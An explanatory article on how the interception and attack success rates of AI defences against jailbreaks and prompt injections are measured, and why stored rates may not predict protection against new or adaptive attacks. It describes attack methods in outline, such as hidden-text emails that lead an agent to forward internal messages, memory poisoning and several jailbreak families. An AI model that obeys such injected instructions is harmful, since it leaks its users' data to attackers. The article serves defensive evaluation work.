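# Past interception rates of AI defences: how they are measured and whether they hold against new attacks

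## Attacks, defences and the rates recorded for them

The interception rate of an AI defence is the share of attacks it stopped, out of those that would have succeeded without it. The systems under attack run on large language models, programs that take in and produce text. Many of these systems now also act for their users by reading a mailbox, editing files or making payments. Developers call a model in that role an agent. A defence is any measure meant to stop an attack, whether a line of instructions, a change to the model's training, a filter or a limit on what the system may do. "Interception rate" is not a standard term. Researchers publish attack success rates, defence success rates and detection rates, which are related but easy to confuse.

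### Jailbreaks, injections and red teaming

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person using the model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report on Google's Gemini models, defines a jailbreak as a user input that aims to get round the model's safety mechanisms. For example, a user jailbreaks a chatbot by getting it to explain how to build a weapon when its developer trained it to refuse.

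In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read later while working for someone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards a month of internal messages to the attacker. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes with no extra effort. Such attacks can work because current models do not reliably separate instructions they should follow from data they should only read. Shi and colleagues found that models that were better at following instructions were in some cases easier to attack, so a more capable model is not automatically safer.

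Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses before someone else does. It began as a search for interesting failures. Google's testers found their first successful injections against Gemini by hand, but they could not keep up with new model versions that way, so they built programs that generate attacks automatically. Companies also pay the public to find attacks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for people who find ways to jailbreak models from the leading developers.

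These attacks are either static, meaning the tester fixed them in advance without regard to the defence under test, or adaptive, meaning somebody designed or searched for them against that particular defence.

### The main kinds of defence

Prompting is the defence that needs the fewest resources. The operator adds instructions to the model's input on how to treat the rest of it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model still follows it.

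Training on attacks changes the model itself. Google generated many injections and trained Gemini 2.5 on them. Shi and colleagues give an example in which the model has to summarise an email containing an injection. Gemini 2.0, without defences, often sends the user's passport number to the attacker in such cases, while Gemini 2.5 warns the user about the attack.

A filter inspects a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters against jailbreaks, calls them guardrails and describes ones that work before the model reads the input, while it computes, or after it has answered. Anthropic's Fable models have filters called classifiers, which block, for example, requests to write code that exploits a security flaw.

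In a secret check, the operator uses something the attacker cannot know. For example, the operator might ask the model to repeat a random code word while it reads a document. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the document has probably diverted it from its task.

Limits by design remove an agent's ability to do harm. If an agent that reads strangers' emails has no means of sending email, it cannot forward anything, even if an injection fools it completely.

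Developers can combine these defences. In its coding agent, Anthropic pairs probes, which inspect material before the model acts on it, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take. Each layer can also obstruct legitimate work, and a filter that blocked every input would have a perfect interception rate. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a defence wrongly blocks. Developers are under pressure to reduce such blocks. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and said that the safeguards were as robust as before. The drop in blocks is not enough to confirm or refute this, because a raw count does not separate harmless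 requests from attacks.

### The rates and the people who reuse them

The usual figure is the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks that a judge scored as successful. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words in the answer, or another model. Some authors report the defence success rate, which is the share of attacks that failed, or 100% minus the ASR.

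Even a single filter can have two different rates. Wang and colleagues count the attacks that passed the filter, and separately count those that also drew a harmful answer from the model. An attack that passes the filter but that the model then refuses counts towards the pass rate but not the attack success rate (ASR).

Testers once wanted mainly to know how a system could fail. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that they now increasingly want a rate, and that researchers routinely use it to argue that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a fix worked, or that a new attack beats an old one. A stored rate is one that someone keeps and reuses in this way. Researchers often reuse the attacks too. Nasr and colleagues point out that new defences are now commonly tested on a fixed collection of old attacks, which worked against some earlier model when they were published.

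People choosing a model or a defence are another audience for these rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of how 78 model releases behaved in safety tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* quotes Zico Kolter, the company's co-founder, as saying that people who download a model and run it themselves want to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in". Early in 2026, VentureBeat presented the rates in one developer's safety report as a guide to the risk a business takes on.

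Developers use evidence about defences to justify a release. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says that strong safeguards allow it to offer Fable to all users. Journalists can base broader claims on a rate. When Anthropic reported that no attack had succeeded against its model Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios, The Decoder ran a headline suggesting that the model may have solved prompt injection in the browser.

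Some guards store the attacks they have encountered and compare each new input with them, without anyone having to consult an interception rate. Developers do something similar when they use stored attacks for training, but Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported a case in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack.

### From 970 in 1,000 to the next attack

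Suppose a company records that its filter stopped 970 of 1,000 attacks. The attack success rate (ASR) is 3%, so the interception rate is 97%. Those figures may describe the 1,000 attacks accurately, but the company keeps the record because it wants to know whether the filter will stop the next one.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this step with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, but a doctor who recommends the new treatment is making a claim about other people. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an ASR is likewise an estimate of a probability over a wider population of attacks. The tester therefore has to define that population by stating what counts as success, which harmful results the attackers seek and how often, and what access and resources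 they have. Without that definition, it is unclear what the 3% is an estimate of.

Random error is the smaller part of the problem. If the 1,000 attacks were independent random draws from the same population as the next attack, the usual 95% confidence interval for the ASR would run from about 2.1% to 4.3%. Most buyers could accept that range, and testing 10,000 attacks would narrow it. But more attacks of the same kind would not correct a faulty judge or an unrepresentative sample, and Chouldechova and colleagues are mainly concerned with these systematic errors.

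Spelled out, the inference from the record to future protection needs six premises:

1. The judge scored the outcomes correctly.
2. The unit in the count is the one that matters.
3. The defence in use is the one that the testers tested.
4. The tested attacks represent the attacks that people had been making.
5. Future attacks will resemble those past attacks.
6. Attackers will not change course because of the defence.

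Conclusion: the defence will stop about 97% of the attacks it meets from now on.

The sections that follow test these premises in order. None of them is idle, as a first look at each will show.

Suppose a filter is recorded as stopping 970 of 1,000 attacks. If the judge missed 30 successful attacks among the 970, the share stopped falls only from 97% to 94%, but the number of successful attacks doubles. The share stopped can also differ from the interception rate, because an interception is an attempt that would have succeeded without the defence and fails because of it. If 960 of the 1,000 attacks would have failed without the filter, only 40 were dangerous. With the recorded 30 successes among those 40, the filter intercepted 10, a rate of 25%.

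It matters whether a rate counts attempts or goals, because attackers can try again. An attempt is one input sent to the system, whereas a goal is the harmful result the attacker wants and may pursue over many attempts. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, or 2.8%, an overall result much like the invented record. That figure would tell a company little about how many people could break its system, since 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about 26%, succeeded at least once. It is also an average across models of very different strength, against which between 0.3% and 11.4% of attempts succeeded.

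A test can easily measure something other than the system in use. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer instead. In one test of coding agents, attackers succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against "Fable 5.1" without injection probes. But Opus 4.8 had served 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and no attack succeeded among the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The figure therefore mostly describes Opus 4.8 and what happens when the classifier passes requests to it. Anthropic reported these details, but a comparison that quoted only the 9.26% would omit them. Results also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported that injections against an earlier model, Opus 4.6, failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, while a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without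 safeguards.

An interception rate also depends on which attacks are in the sample. Attacks that share a method form an attack family, and a defence tends to stop all of a family or none of it. Zorz warned that a red team with thousands of successful injections may have found the same one thousands of times. If 900 of the 1,000 attacks in the record were rewordings of one trick, the 97% would mostly reflect how the filter handles that trick. Testers who remove duplicates still have to choose which attacks to keep. For its injection benchmark, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. That is sensible for a demanding test, but these attacks are harder to stop than a random sample of what people try, so a rate measured on them is not an estimate of the everyday rate.

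Even a rate measured on a fair sample of past attacks goes out of date when the defence starts to meet different attacks, a change called distribution shift. The Decoder gave the attack success rate of Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0% within 15 attempts. In Anthropic's report of September 2026, the figure for the same model was 4.8%, on a version of the benchmark with 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios. The new attacks may not account for the whole rise, because the testers had also begun to let an older model answer some requests. Shi and colleagues consider it intractable to list all possible attacks, so even an updated collection will leave some out.

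The comparison with medicine fails because it assumes that attackers won't change their approach. A broken bone heals the same way whether or not anyone has published a trial on it, but an attacker who finds that a filter blocks one approach can study the filter and use what 970 failed attempts revealed to look for another. Anthropic cautions that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

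## What counts as an interception

Testers can usually see that an attack failed, but not whether the defence stopped it. Some attacks would have failed anyway, and a company that credits those failures to its filter will overestimate how many attacks the filter will stop later.

### How an attempt can end

In the earlier example of an agent summarising an inbox that contains an email with hidden instructions, only a block by an added defence can count as an interception, and only if the messages would otherwise have gone out. For instance, the model may begin to follow the instructions until a block on outgoing mail stops it. There is no interception if the model detects the attack and refuses on its own, or if the messages reach the attacker. Nor is there one if the attack is too weak to work, because the model misses the hidden text or gets the forwarding command wrong.

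Whether a refusal counts as unaided or as an interception depends on the defence being tested. The developer of a filter will count the model's refusals as unaided, since they happen without the filter. The people who gave the model its safety training may count the same refusals as interceptions, because training is also a defence. An interception rate therefore needs a stated baseline, which is the same system with one named defence removed.

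Many tests do not record enough to separate these outcomes. The automated judge in *Divide and Inject* (2026), a study of injections that arrive in fragments, returns only "Success" or "Failure", so an agent that refused, one that ignored the injection and one that acted on unrelated material all count as "Failure". *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies attacks that plant false memories in agents, uses finer categories: refused, ignored, accepted but not stored, and ambiguous. However, it counts replies suppressed by a content filter as "refused", so its results do not separate blocks by the filter from refusals by the model.

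The distinction matters for prediction because attackers can fix some failures more easily than others. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) separates principled rejection, in which the agent recognises an injected instruction as illegitimate, from incidental bypass, in which the agent passes over the instruction because it does not fit the task. Safety training strengthens principled rejection. Incidental bypass depends on the mismatch between the injection and the task, so it offers little protection once an attacker writes an injection that fits the task better. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. The paper's example of principled rejection is an agent that received an instruction to change permissions during an audit and reported only that the audit was complete. Because the agent never mentioned the instruction, its response would fit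 incidental bypass just as well.

### Refusal, interception and penetration

*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) replaces the single attack success rate (ASR) with a separate rate for each outcome. In Han's experiment, one agent sent tasks to another and tried to make it install a tool that would send back a decoy secret file that Han had planted. The targets were three agent programs, each running on five models. Han sorted the main experiment's 1,200 runs by where the attack ended up, regardless of what the agent had said.

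| Outcome | What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic refusal | The model recognised the attack and took no malicious action | 609 | 50.8% |
| Partial delivery | The agent carried out part of the attack, or the attack failed for a reason unrelated to the agent program's protections | 17 | 1.4% |
| Agent-layer interception | The model went along, but a permission check, a sandbox or a similar mechanism stopped the attack | 234 | 19.5% |
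| Penetration | The secret file reached the attacker | 340 | 28.3% |

The penetration rate of 28.3% is the ordinary attack success rate (ASR). It doesn't show that 49.2% of the attacks got past the model's judgement and that the agent programs then stopped many of these. Readers need the 49.2% figure to choose a model, and the number stopped afterwards to choose an agent program.

Han's "interception rate" of 19.5% is a share of all runs, so it depends on how often the models refuse. If a model refused every attack, the agent program would have nothing to stop and would score zero, however good its protections were. Among the 574 runs that ended in either agent-layer interception or penetration, the protections stopped 40.8%. That is closer to an interception rate as defined here, but some of the 234 intercepted attacks might have failed at a later step anyway, and nobody reran them with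 the protections switched off to check. The small class of partial deliveries also includes two runs that failed because the model provider rejected the login, not because of any defence.

Han mainly studied a label, a notice attached to incoming messages that told the model not to trust them. For this defence, Han ran the attack both with and without the label. On the agent program OpenClaw, the penetration rate was 73% without a label and 18% with a strongly worded one. On Claude Code, it was 68% without and 2% with. The label's interception rates were therefore about 75% and 97%. The label works by getting the model to refuse, so hardly any of this reduction appears in the class that Han calls interception. On OpenClaw, partial deliveries and agent-layer interceptions together made up 11% of runs without the label and 10% with it, so a reader who looked only at the "interception" column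 might conclude that the label had no effect.

Even this comparison has a weakness, because the runs with and without the label took place on different days. Han tested a milder label in a smaller experiment that alternated between the two conditions within one day. On OpenClaw, penetration fell from 83.3% to 76.7%, an interception rate of 8%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison across days had given the same label an interception rate of 33%. Something else had probably changed between the batches, perhaps through an unannounced model update. A tester needs to measure both rates under the same conditions before crediting a defence with the difference.

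### Three percentages from the same test

Suppose a company tests a guard with 1,000 attack attempts. With the guard off, 400 succeed. With it on, 40 succeed, and the guard flags 800. If every flag blocks the attempt and the guard never causes an attack to succeed, the attempts divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have succeeded without the guard | 360 | 40 | 400 |
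| Would have failed anyway | 440 | 160 | 600 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The company can truthfully report that the system stopped 96% of the attempts (960 of 1,000), that the guard flagged 80% (800 of 1,000), or that the guard intercepted 90% of those that would otherwise have succeeded (360 of 400). The 90% measures what the guard adds. The 96% includes the 600 attempts that would have failed anyway, so the system would score 60% without any guard. The 80% measures how often the guard flagged an attempt, and more than half of those flags were on attempts that posed no danger.

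The share stopped also depends on how strong the attacks are. If the company repeated the test with stronger attacks, of which 800 in 1,000 would succeed without the guard, and the guard again intercepted 90% of those, then 80 would get through. The share stopped would fall to 92%, even though the guard was as good as before. A tester could also inflate the share stopped by adding weak attacks.

The table assumes that each attempt would have the same outcome every time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The 360 is then an estimate, obtained by subtracting one total from another, and the tester cannot be certain which attempts the guard intercepted. It is also a net figure, since any attack that succeeds only because of the guard reduces it.

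Interceptions are harder to count in a system in public use, because nobody runs it without its guard. Its log may contain the 800 flags and perhaps some of the 40 successes, but not the 400. To estimate that number, the operator would have to replay a sample of the attempts on an isolated copy with the guard switched off. Without such a replay, a figure from live traffic is a flag rate, even if the operator calls it an interception rate.

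### Hard cases

Some agents keep notes on past tasks and consult them later, so attackers can try to influence what the notes say. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against this by giving agents paired histories, one clean and one poisoned. In scope poisoning, every record in the history is genuine, but together they lead the agent to apply a rule where it does not hold. One of the defences, A-MemGuard, compares an agent's memories and quarantines those that seem inconsistent with the rest. When the agent ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the guard intervened in 46.49% of its checks on clean histories and 17.94% of its checks on poisoned ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that clean histories can be varied enough to look suspicious and that poisoned ones can be perfectly consistent.

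This guard lowered the ASR only from 70.4% to 66.1%, an interception rate of about 6%, and the confidence intervals for the two figures overlap. Counting its interventions on the poisoned histories would make it look moderately useful. In path poisoning, the attacker changes only the order in which the agent takes in its experiences. Against this attack, the guard again intervened more often on clean histories than on poisoned ones (34.05% against 28.71%), but the ASR fell from 56.8% to 21.4%, an interception rate of 62%. So a guard may intercept many attacks even if it doesn't intervene more often on poisoned histories than on clean ones.

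A defence can also make attacks more successful. A-MemGuard raised the ASR from 19.1% to 30.7% when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and the attack used fabricated evidence, which is a net interception rate of −61%. Counting flags or blocks could not have shown this, because a count cannot go below zero.

Pan and colleagues also limited their ASR to questions that the agent answered correctly both with no memory and with a clean memory, so that the attack was not credited with errors it had not caused. The definition of an interception likewise avoids crediting the defence with attack failures it did not cause. The choice of denominator for ASR affected the ranking of models. On questions that the agents answered in their own words, the average ASR was 65.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 61.9% for Qwen3.8-Flash. When Pan and colleagues divided the same successes by all the questions on which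 the attack could have made a difference, the figures were 37.2% and 42.1%, which made DeepSeek the less vulnerable of the two.

Some rates also count harmless requests. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) describes a defence that answers suspicious users with vague bait questions to draw out their intentions. The paper's "Defense Efficacy Rate" adds the attacks blocked to the harmless requests let through and divides the sum by all requests. If 900 of 1,000 requests are harmless, a system with no defence scores 90%. In the paper's one reported experiment, the new system scored 98.05%, against 19.96% for the model GPT-4o with its own protections. The dataset contained no harmless requests, so these figures are ordinary defence success rates, and the results table labels them as such. If both figures come from the same attacks, the new system intercepted about 97.6%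 of those that GPT-4o would have let through. Without harmless requests, the experiment cannot support the paper's further claim that the system preserves the experience of ordinary users.

A rate becomes meaningless if one program serves as both the filter and the judge. The filter blocks every answer that the program considers harmful, so the program then finds none to count, and the ASR is zero even if harmful answers got through. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) relied on human judges for this reason in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, a study of how to stop models from helping users build bombs. But in automated attacks on other developers' filters, they still used their own classifier to pick out answers that looked harmful, and they acknowledged that an answer that fooled both the filter and the classifier would go unnoticed. The risk of using one program for both jobs is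 a practical one, because one of the filters they tested was a classifier from the benchmark HarmBench that other researchers use as a judge.

Finally, an interception rate does not account for harmless requests that are wrongly blocked. A guard that blocks everything has a perfect rate, and all of its interceptions are genuine. Even a guard that blocks half of all inputs at random has a rate of 50%. To measure wrongful blocking, Wang, Hughes and colleagues set the threshold of each adjustable filter so that it caught every successful jailbreak, and then reported how many harmless requests it would refuse. Their own classifier missed only one of 321 stored attacks (0.3%), but it had no threshold to adjust. It could have caught that attack only by rejecting every input, so it was scored as refusing 100% of harmless requests.

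### The true criterion and the judge

All of these figures depend on a person or an automated system judging which attempts succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the true success criterion, *s*, from the judge, *J*, that stands in for it. Given a request and the system's response, *s* returns 1 if the response is the undesirable behaviour in question and 0 if it is not. Where a company policy defines that behaviour, they suggest thinking of *s* as an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks the policy. Testers want to draw conclusions about *s*, but they generally have no direct access to it and observe only the verdicts of *J*.

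The judge may apply the criterion badly, which is measurement error, or the criterion itself may be poor. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule that a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this rule without mistakes, but the resulting rate would not measure safety.

The requests in a test can also be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests listed under political activities in one published set of supposedly harmful requests. They found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Another request in the set asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions. A model that answers such a question has done no harm, but the test may record a successful attack. If a guard blocks the question, the test records an interception, although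 the block is a false positive. Such errors inflate the measured interception rates of the strictest guards most.

Measurement error has a simple formula. Let the judge's sensitivity be the share of truly successful attacks that it scores as successes, and its false alarm rate the share of failed attacks that it wrongly scores as successes. If these rates are the same for every response in the test, then on average:

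observed ASR = sensitivity × true ASR + false alarm rate × (1 − true ASR)

Chouldechova and colleagues show by example that a judge's overall accuracy is not enough to make a comparison fair. The true attack success rate (ASR) is 50% for both of their systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet it gives an ASR of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge correctly labels 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes. On the second system, the rates are 90% and 30%.

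A judge's error rate can depend on both the model and the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a request may produce more confused answers, which common judges sometimes score as successful attacks.

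### How much the choice of judge matters

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of changing the judge. They ran eight known attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and scored the results in three ways. A keyword rule counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each answer a risk score. A language model, Qwen3-30B, followed a written rubric to check for a refusal and rate how specific and how convincing the answer was, each from 1 to 5. An answer rated 3 on both scales falls just short of success, and raising either rating to 4 makes it a success.

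The scoring methods disagreed most on an attack that translates requests into languages that are rare in models' training text. Of 150 cases, the keyword rule counted 144 as successes, the classifier 94 and the rubric judge 4. The attack ranked first of the eight under both the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 answers that the scoring procedure had selected for one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal phrase but give no help with the request.

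A company that switched from the keyword rule to the rubric between two tests would see the ASR of this attack fall from 96.0% to 2.7% without changing its defences. The rubric judge can also count more successes than another judge. For an attack that wraps the request in a fictional story, it found 56 in 150, while the classifier found none.

These results do not settle which judge is right. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the individual answers and did not validate the rubric judge. When an attack produced several answers to one request, the three procedures also chose among them differently, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole gap. Qwen3-30B also helped write the prompts for the attack that the rubric judge rated most successful, at 79 of 150, compared with 10 of 150 under the classifier. In a separate experiment with no attack, the team sent each plain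 request to one model 100 times. The keyword rule found at least one success for 100% of the requests, the classifier for 80% and the rubric judge for 50%. A person's informal reading gave about 42%, which is weak evidence for the rubric judge.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges on two sets of answers that people had already scored. The judge JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with people most often, in 92.3% of cases on one set and 95.2% on the other. Its false alarm rates were 5.8% and 3.9%. On similar answers, JADES would therefore give an ASR of roughly 4% to 6% to a defence that had let nothing through.

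A judge can have high accuracy and still badly misstate the attack success rate (ASR). On the second set, the JailbreakBench judge was right in 85.5% of cases, but only 73 of the 330 answers were real successes, so labelling every answer "failed" would have been right in 78%. Only 64.7% of the answers the judge scored as successes really were. Mu's figures imply that it found 55 of the 73 successes, missed 18 and raised 30 false alarms. The misses partly offset the false alarms, giving an ASR of 26% where the true figure is 22%. If a good defence made successes rare, there would be too few misses to offset the false alarms. With the same error rates and a true ASR of 4%, the measured ASR would be about 14%.

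That projection is probably too pessimistic for everyday use, because Mu's second set leaves out plain refusals, which are easier to score. The teams behind JADES and another of the six judges each created one of the two sets, and may have built their own idea of success into it. Mu also ran five of the judges on the same model, which makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the judges as published may perform differently. Both sets are in English, so they don't test the judges on the translated requests that caused the widest disagreement in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

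Because human labels are expensive, testers often check one model's verdicts against another's. For *MemForm*, Pan and colleagues had two other models review a sample of the main judge's verdicts, and the models agreed with 94.9% and 92.9% of them. The researchers present this as evidence of consistency, not accuracy, since all three models could be making the same mistakes.

### Correcting for judge error

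If a tester knows a judge's error rates, the formula can be turned round:

true ASR = (observed ASR − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 attacks on a defended system succeed, a true ASR of 5%. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 3%. It finds 45 of the 50 successes and, on average, wrongly counts 28.5 of the 950 failures as successes, so the observed ASR is 7.35%. The correction gives (7.35 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), which is 5%.

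Now suppose attackers adopt a new style, such as one that produces answers in an unusual format, and the judge recognises only half of the successes. The true ASR is still 5%, but the judge counts 25 successes and the same 28.5 false alarms, so the measured ASR is 5.35%. The defence seems to have improved by two percentage points, although just as many attacks get through.

An interception rate combines two observed figures, so judge error affects it differently from an ASR. In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 attempts succeeded without the guard and 40 with it, a true interception rate of 90%. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 3% false alarms would on average count 378 and 64.8 successes, giving an interception rate of 83%. If its sensitivity fell to 50%, it would count 218 and 48.8, giving a rate of 78%. The drop in sensitivity lowers the measured ASR, which makes the defence look better,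 but it also lowers the interception rate, because false alarms make up a larger share of the few successes counted with the guard. These figures assume that the guard does not change the judge's error rates, but a guard that rewrites answers to look partly helpful, as the honeypot system does, may well change them.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates, and small mistakes in them matter when success rates are low. If the judge's false alarm rate is really 3%, the observed 7.35% should be corrected to 5%, but an estimate of 2% would give 6.1% and an estimate of 4% would give 3.9%. False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if an attacker tries each goal 50 times and always fails, a judge with a 1% false alarm rate would still record a success for about 39.5% of the goals, assuming its errors are independent.

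Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers measure and report a judge's performance separately for each target system and each method of attack. For a stored rate, this means having people label a new sample of answers whenever a different style of attack appears. If a tester in the example above skipped that step and corrected the observed 5.35% with the old sensitivity of 90%, they would estimate the true ASR at 2.7%, little more than half the real one.

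## Attempts, goals and attackers: what the rate is counted over

Even if a judge scores every attempt correctly, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on whether the tester counts attempts, goals or attackers. Suppose 40 people attack a chatbot, pursuing 50 goals over 1,000 attempts, and 30 attempts succeed. Those 30 attempts achieve 12 of the 50 goals and come from six of the 40 people. The ASR is then 3% per attempt, 24% per goal and 15% per attacker.

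The attack success rate is usually lowest when counted per attempt, because the count includes every failure of a persistent attacker. An attacker who fails 32 times and succeeds on the 33rd try has achieved the goal, even though the defence stopped 97% of the attempts.

### How repeated attempts add up

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a goal succeeds. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance that all *K* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

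P(success within *K* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (*p* = 1%), so an attacker who makes 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. They caution that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks or when requests differ in difficulty.

Differences in difficulty between goals can change the result a great deal. Suppose *p* is 10% for a tenth of the goals and zero for the rest. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 90 attempts at each goal, the attacker has achieved only about 10% of them, and further attempts cannot achieve the other nine tenths. For a given average, the share of goals achieved is highest when all goals are equally hard, so putting an average ASR into the formula gives an upper limit on that share, provided that attackers do not improve with practice.

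The same problem affects interception rates. Suppose that, without a defence, *p* is 10% for every goal. Defence A lowers it to 1% for every goal. Defence B protects nine tenths of the goals completely and does nothing for the rest.

| Attempts per goal | Goals achieved without a defence | With defence A | With defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 90 | almost 100% | 60% | 10% |

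Both defences have an interception rate of 90% when it is counted over attempts. When it is counted over goals after 90 attempts, the rate is 40% for A and still 90% for B. A buyer who knows only the rate per attempt cannot tell the two kinds of defence apart. But B is no better than having no defence against an attacker who wants one of the goals it leaves open.

### Retries, budgets and variants in experiments

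Repeating a request can produce successes without any jailbreak. In the experiment described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times, and the rubric judge found at least one success for half the requests. When they had collected only one answer per request from the same model, none of the three judges found any successes. The team used the default randomness setting of the program that ran the model, rather than raising it to help the attack.

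Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out. They leave open whether some of the extra successes were incoherent answers that the judge accepted. Either way, a fair test of an attack that makes 100 attempts per goal should compare it with 100 plain requests per goal, because repetition alone may explain some of its successes.

The number of attempts can also determine which of two attacks looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues tested DeepInception, the fictional-story attack, and an attack that keeps rewording the request on the model Vicuna-7B. DeepInception had one answer per goal and achieved 32% of the goals. The rewording attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and achieved 64%. When they allowed DeepInception five answers per goal and limited the rewording attack to one such search, DeepInception rose to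 66% and the rewording attack fell to 16%.

The rewording attack had fewer starting points as well as fewer attempts, and the team did not repeat the runs, so it is unclear how much of the reversal is due to the number of attempts. DeepInception's rise is easier to interpret. If *p* were 32% for every goal, the formula would predict success on 85% of goals within five attempts. The observed rate was 66%, which is consistent with some goals being much harder than others.

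Attackers can also vary an attack instead of repeating it. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, point out that many attacks have settings, and that researchers often report the ASR for only one or a few of them. They propose two further measures:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR

union coverage = share of goals that at least one variant achieved

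Variant sensitivity is zero if all variants work equally well, and approaches one if a single variant accounts for nearly all the successes. Maple and colleagues tried both measures on 100 harmful requests. One attack, PAIR, uses a model to refine its prompts and comes with three templates. Against Mistral-7B, the best template achieved 69% of the goals and the three together 88%. A second attack, bijection learning, teaches the target a code and then makes the request in that code. Against the same model, the best of its 36 variants achieved 81% of the goals and all 36 together achieved every goal. The mean across variants was about 16%, which gives a variant sensitivity of 0.80. Against the more resistant Llama-3.1-8B, the best variant achieved 17% and all 36 together 43%.

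A developer who tests a defence only against the best variant may therefore miss goals that other variants would achieve. But both measures depend on which variants the tester includes. Excluding the 15 of 36 variants that never succeeded against Mistral-7B would change the mean to 27% and the variant sensitivity to 0.66, although the danger would be the same. Trying all 36 variants also means making 36 attempts at each goal, so some of the gain in union coverage may come from repetition. Maple and colleagues did not report what the best variant would have achieved in 36 attempts.

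### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested one family of filters in enough different ways to show how much the interception rate depends on what it is counted over. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model generated the training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

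The best-known figures are rates per attempt. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, the company generated 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, which gives an interception rate of 95%. The 86% is high partly because Sharma and colleagues had removed prompts that failed even against a model with no safety training.

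On a sample of prompts written by human testers, the ASR was only about 14% without classifiers. The testers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filters, so even a model without safety training gave a harmful answer only about 16% of the time. With an earlier version of the classifiers, the ASR on this sample was 0.5%, an interception rate of about 96%. The two tests give nearly the same interception rate, although the ASR with classifiers is almost nine times as high in one as in the other.

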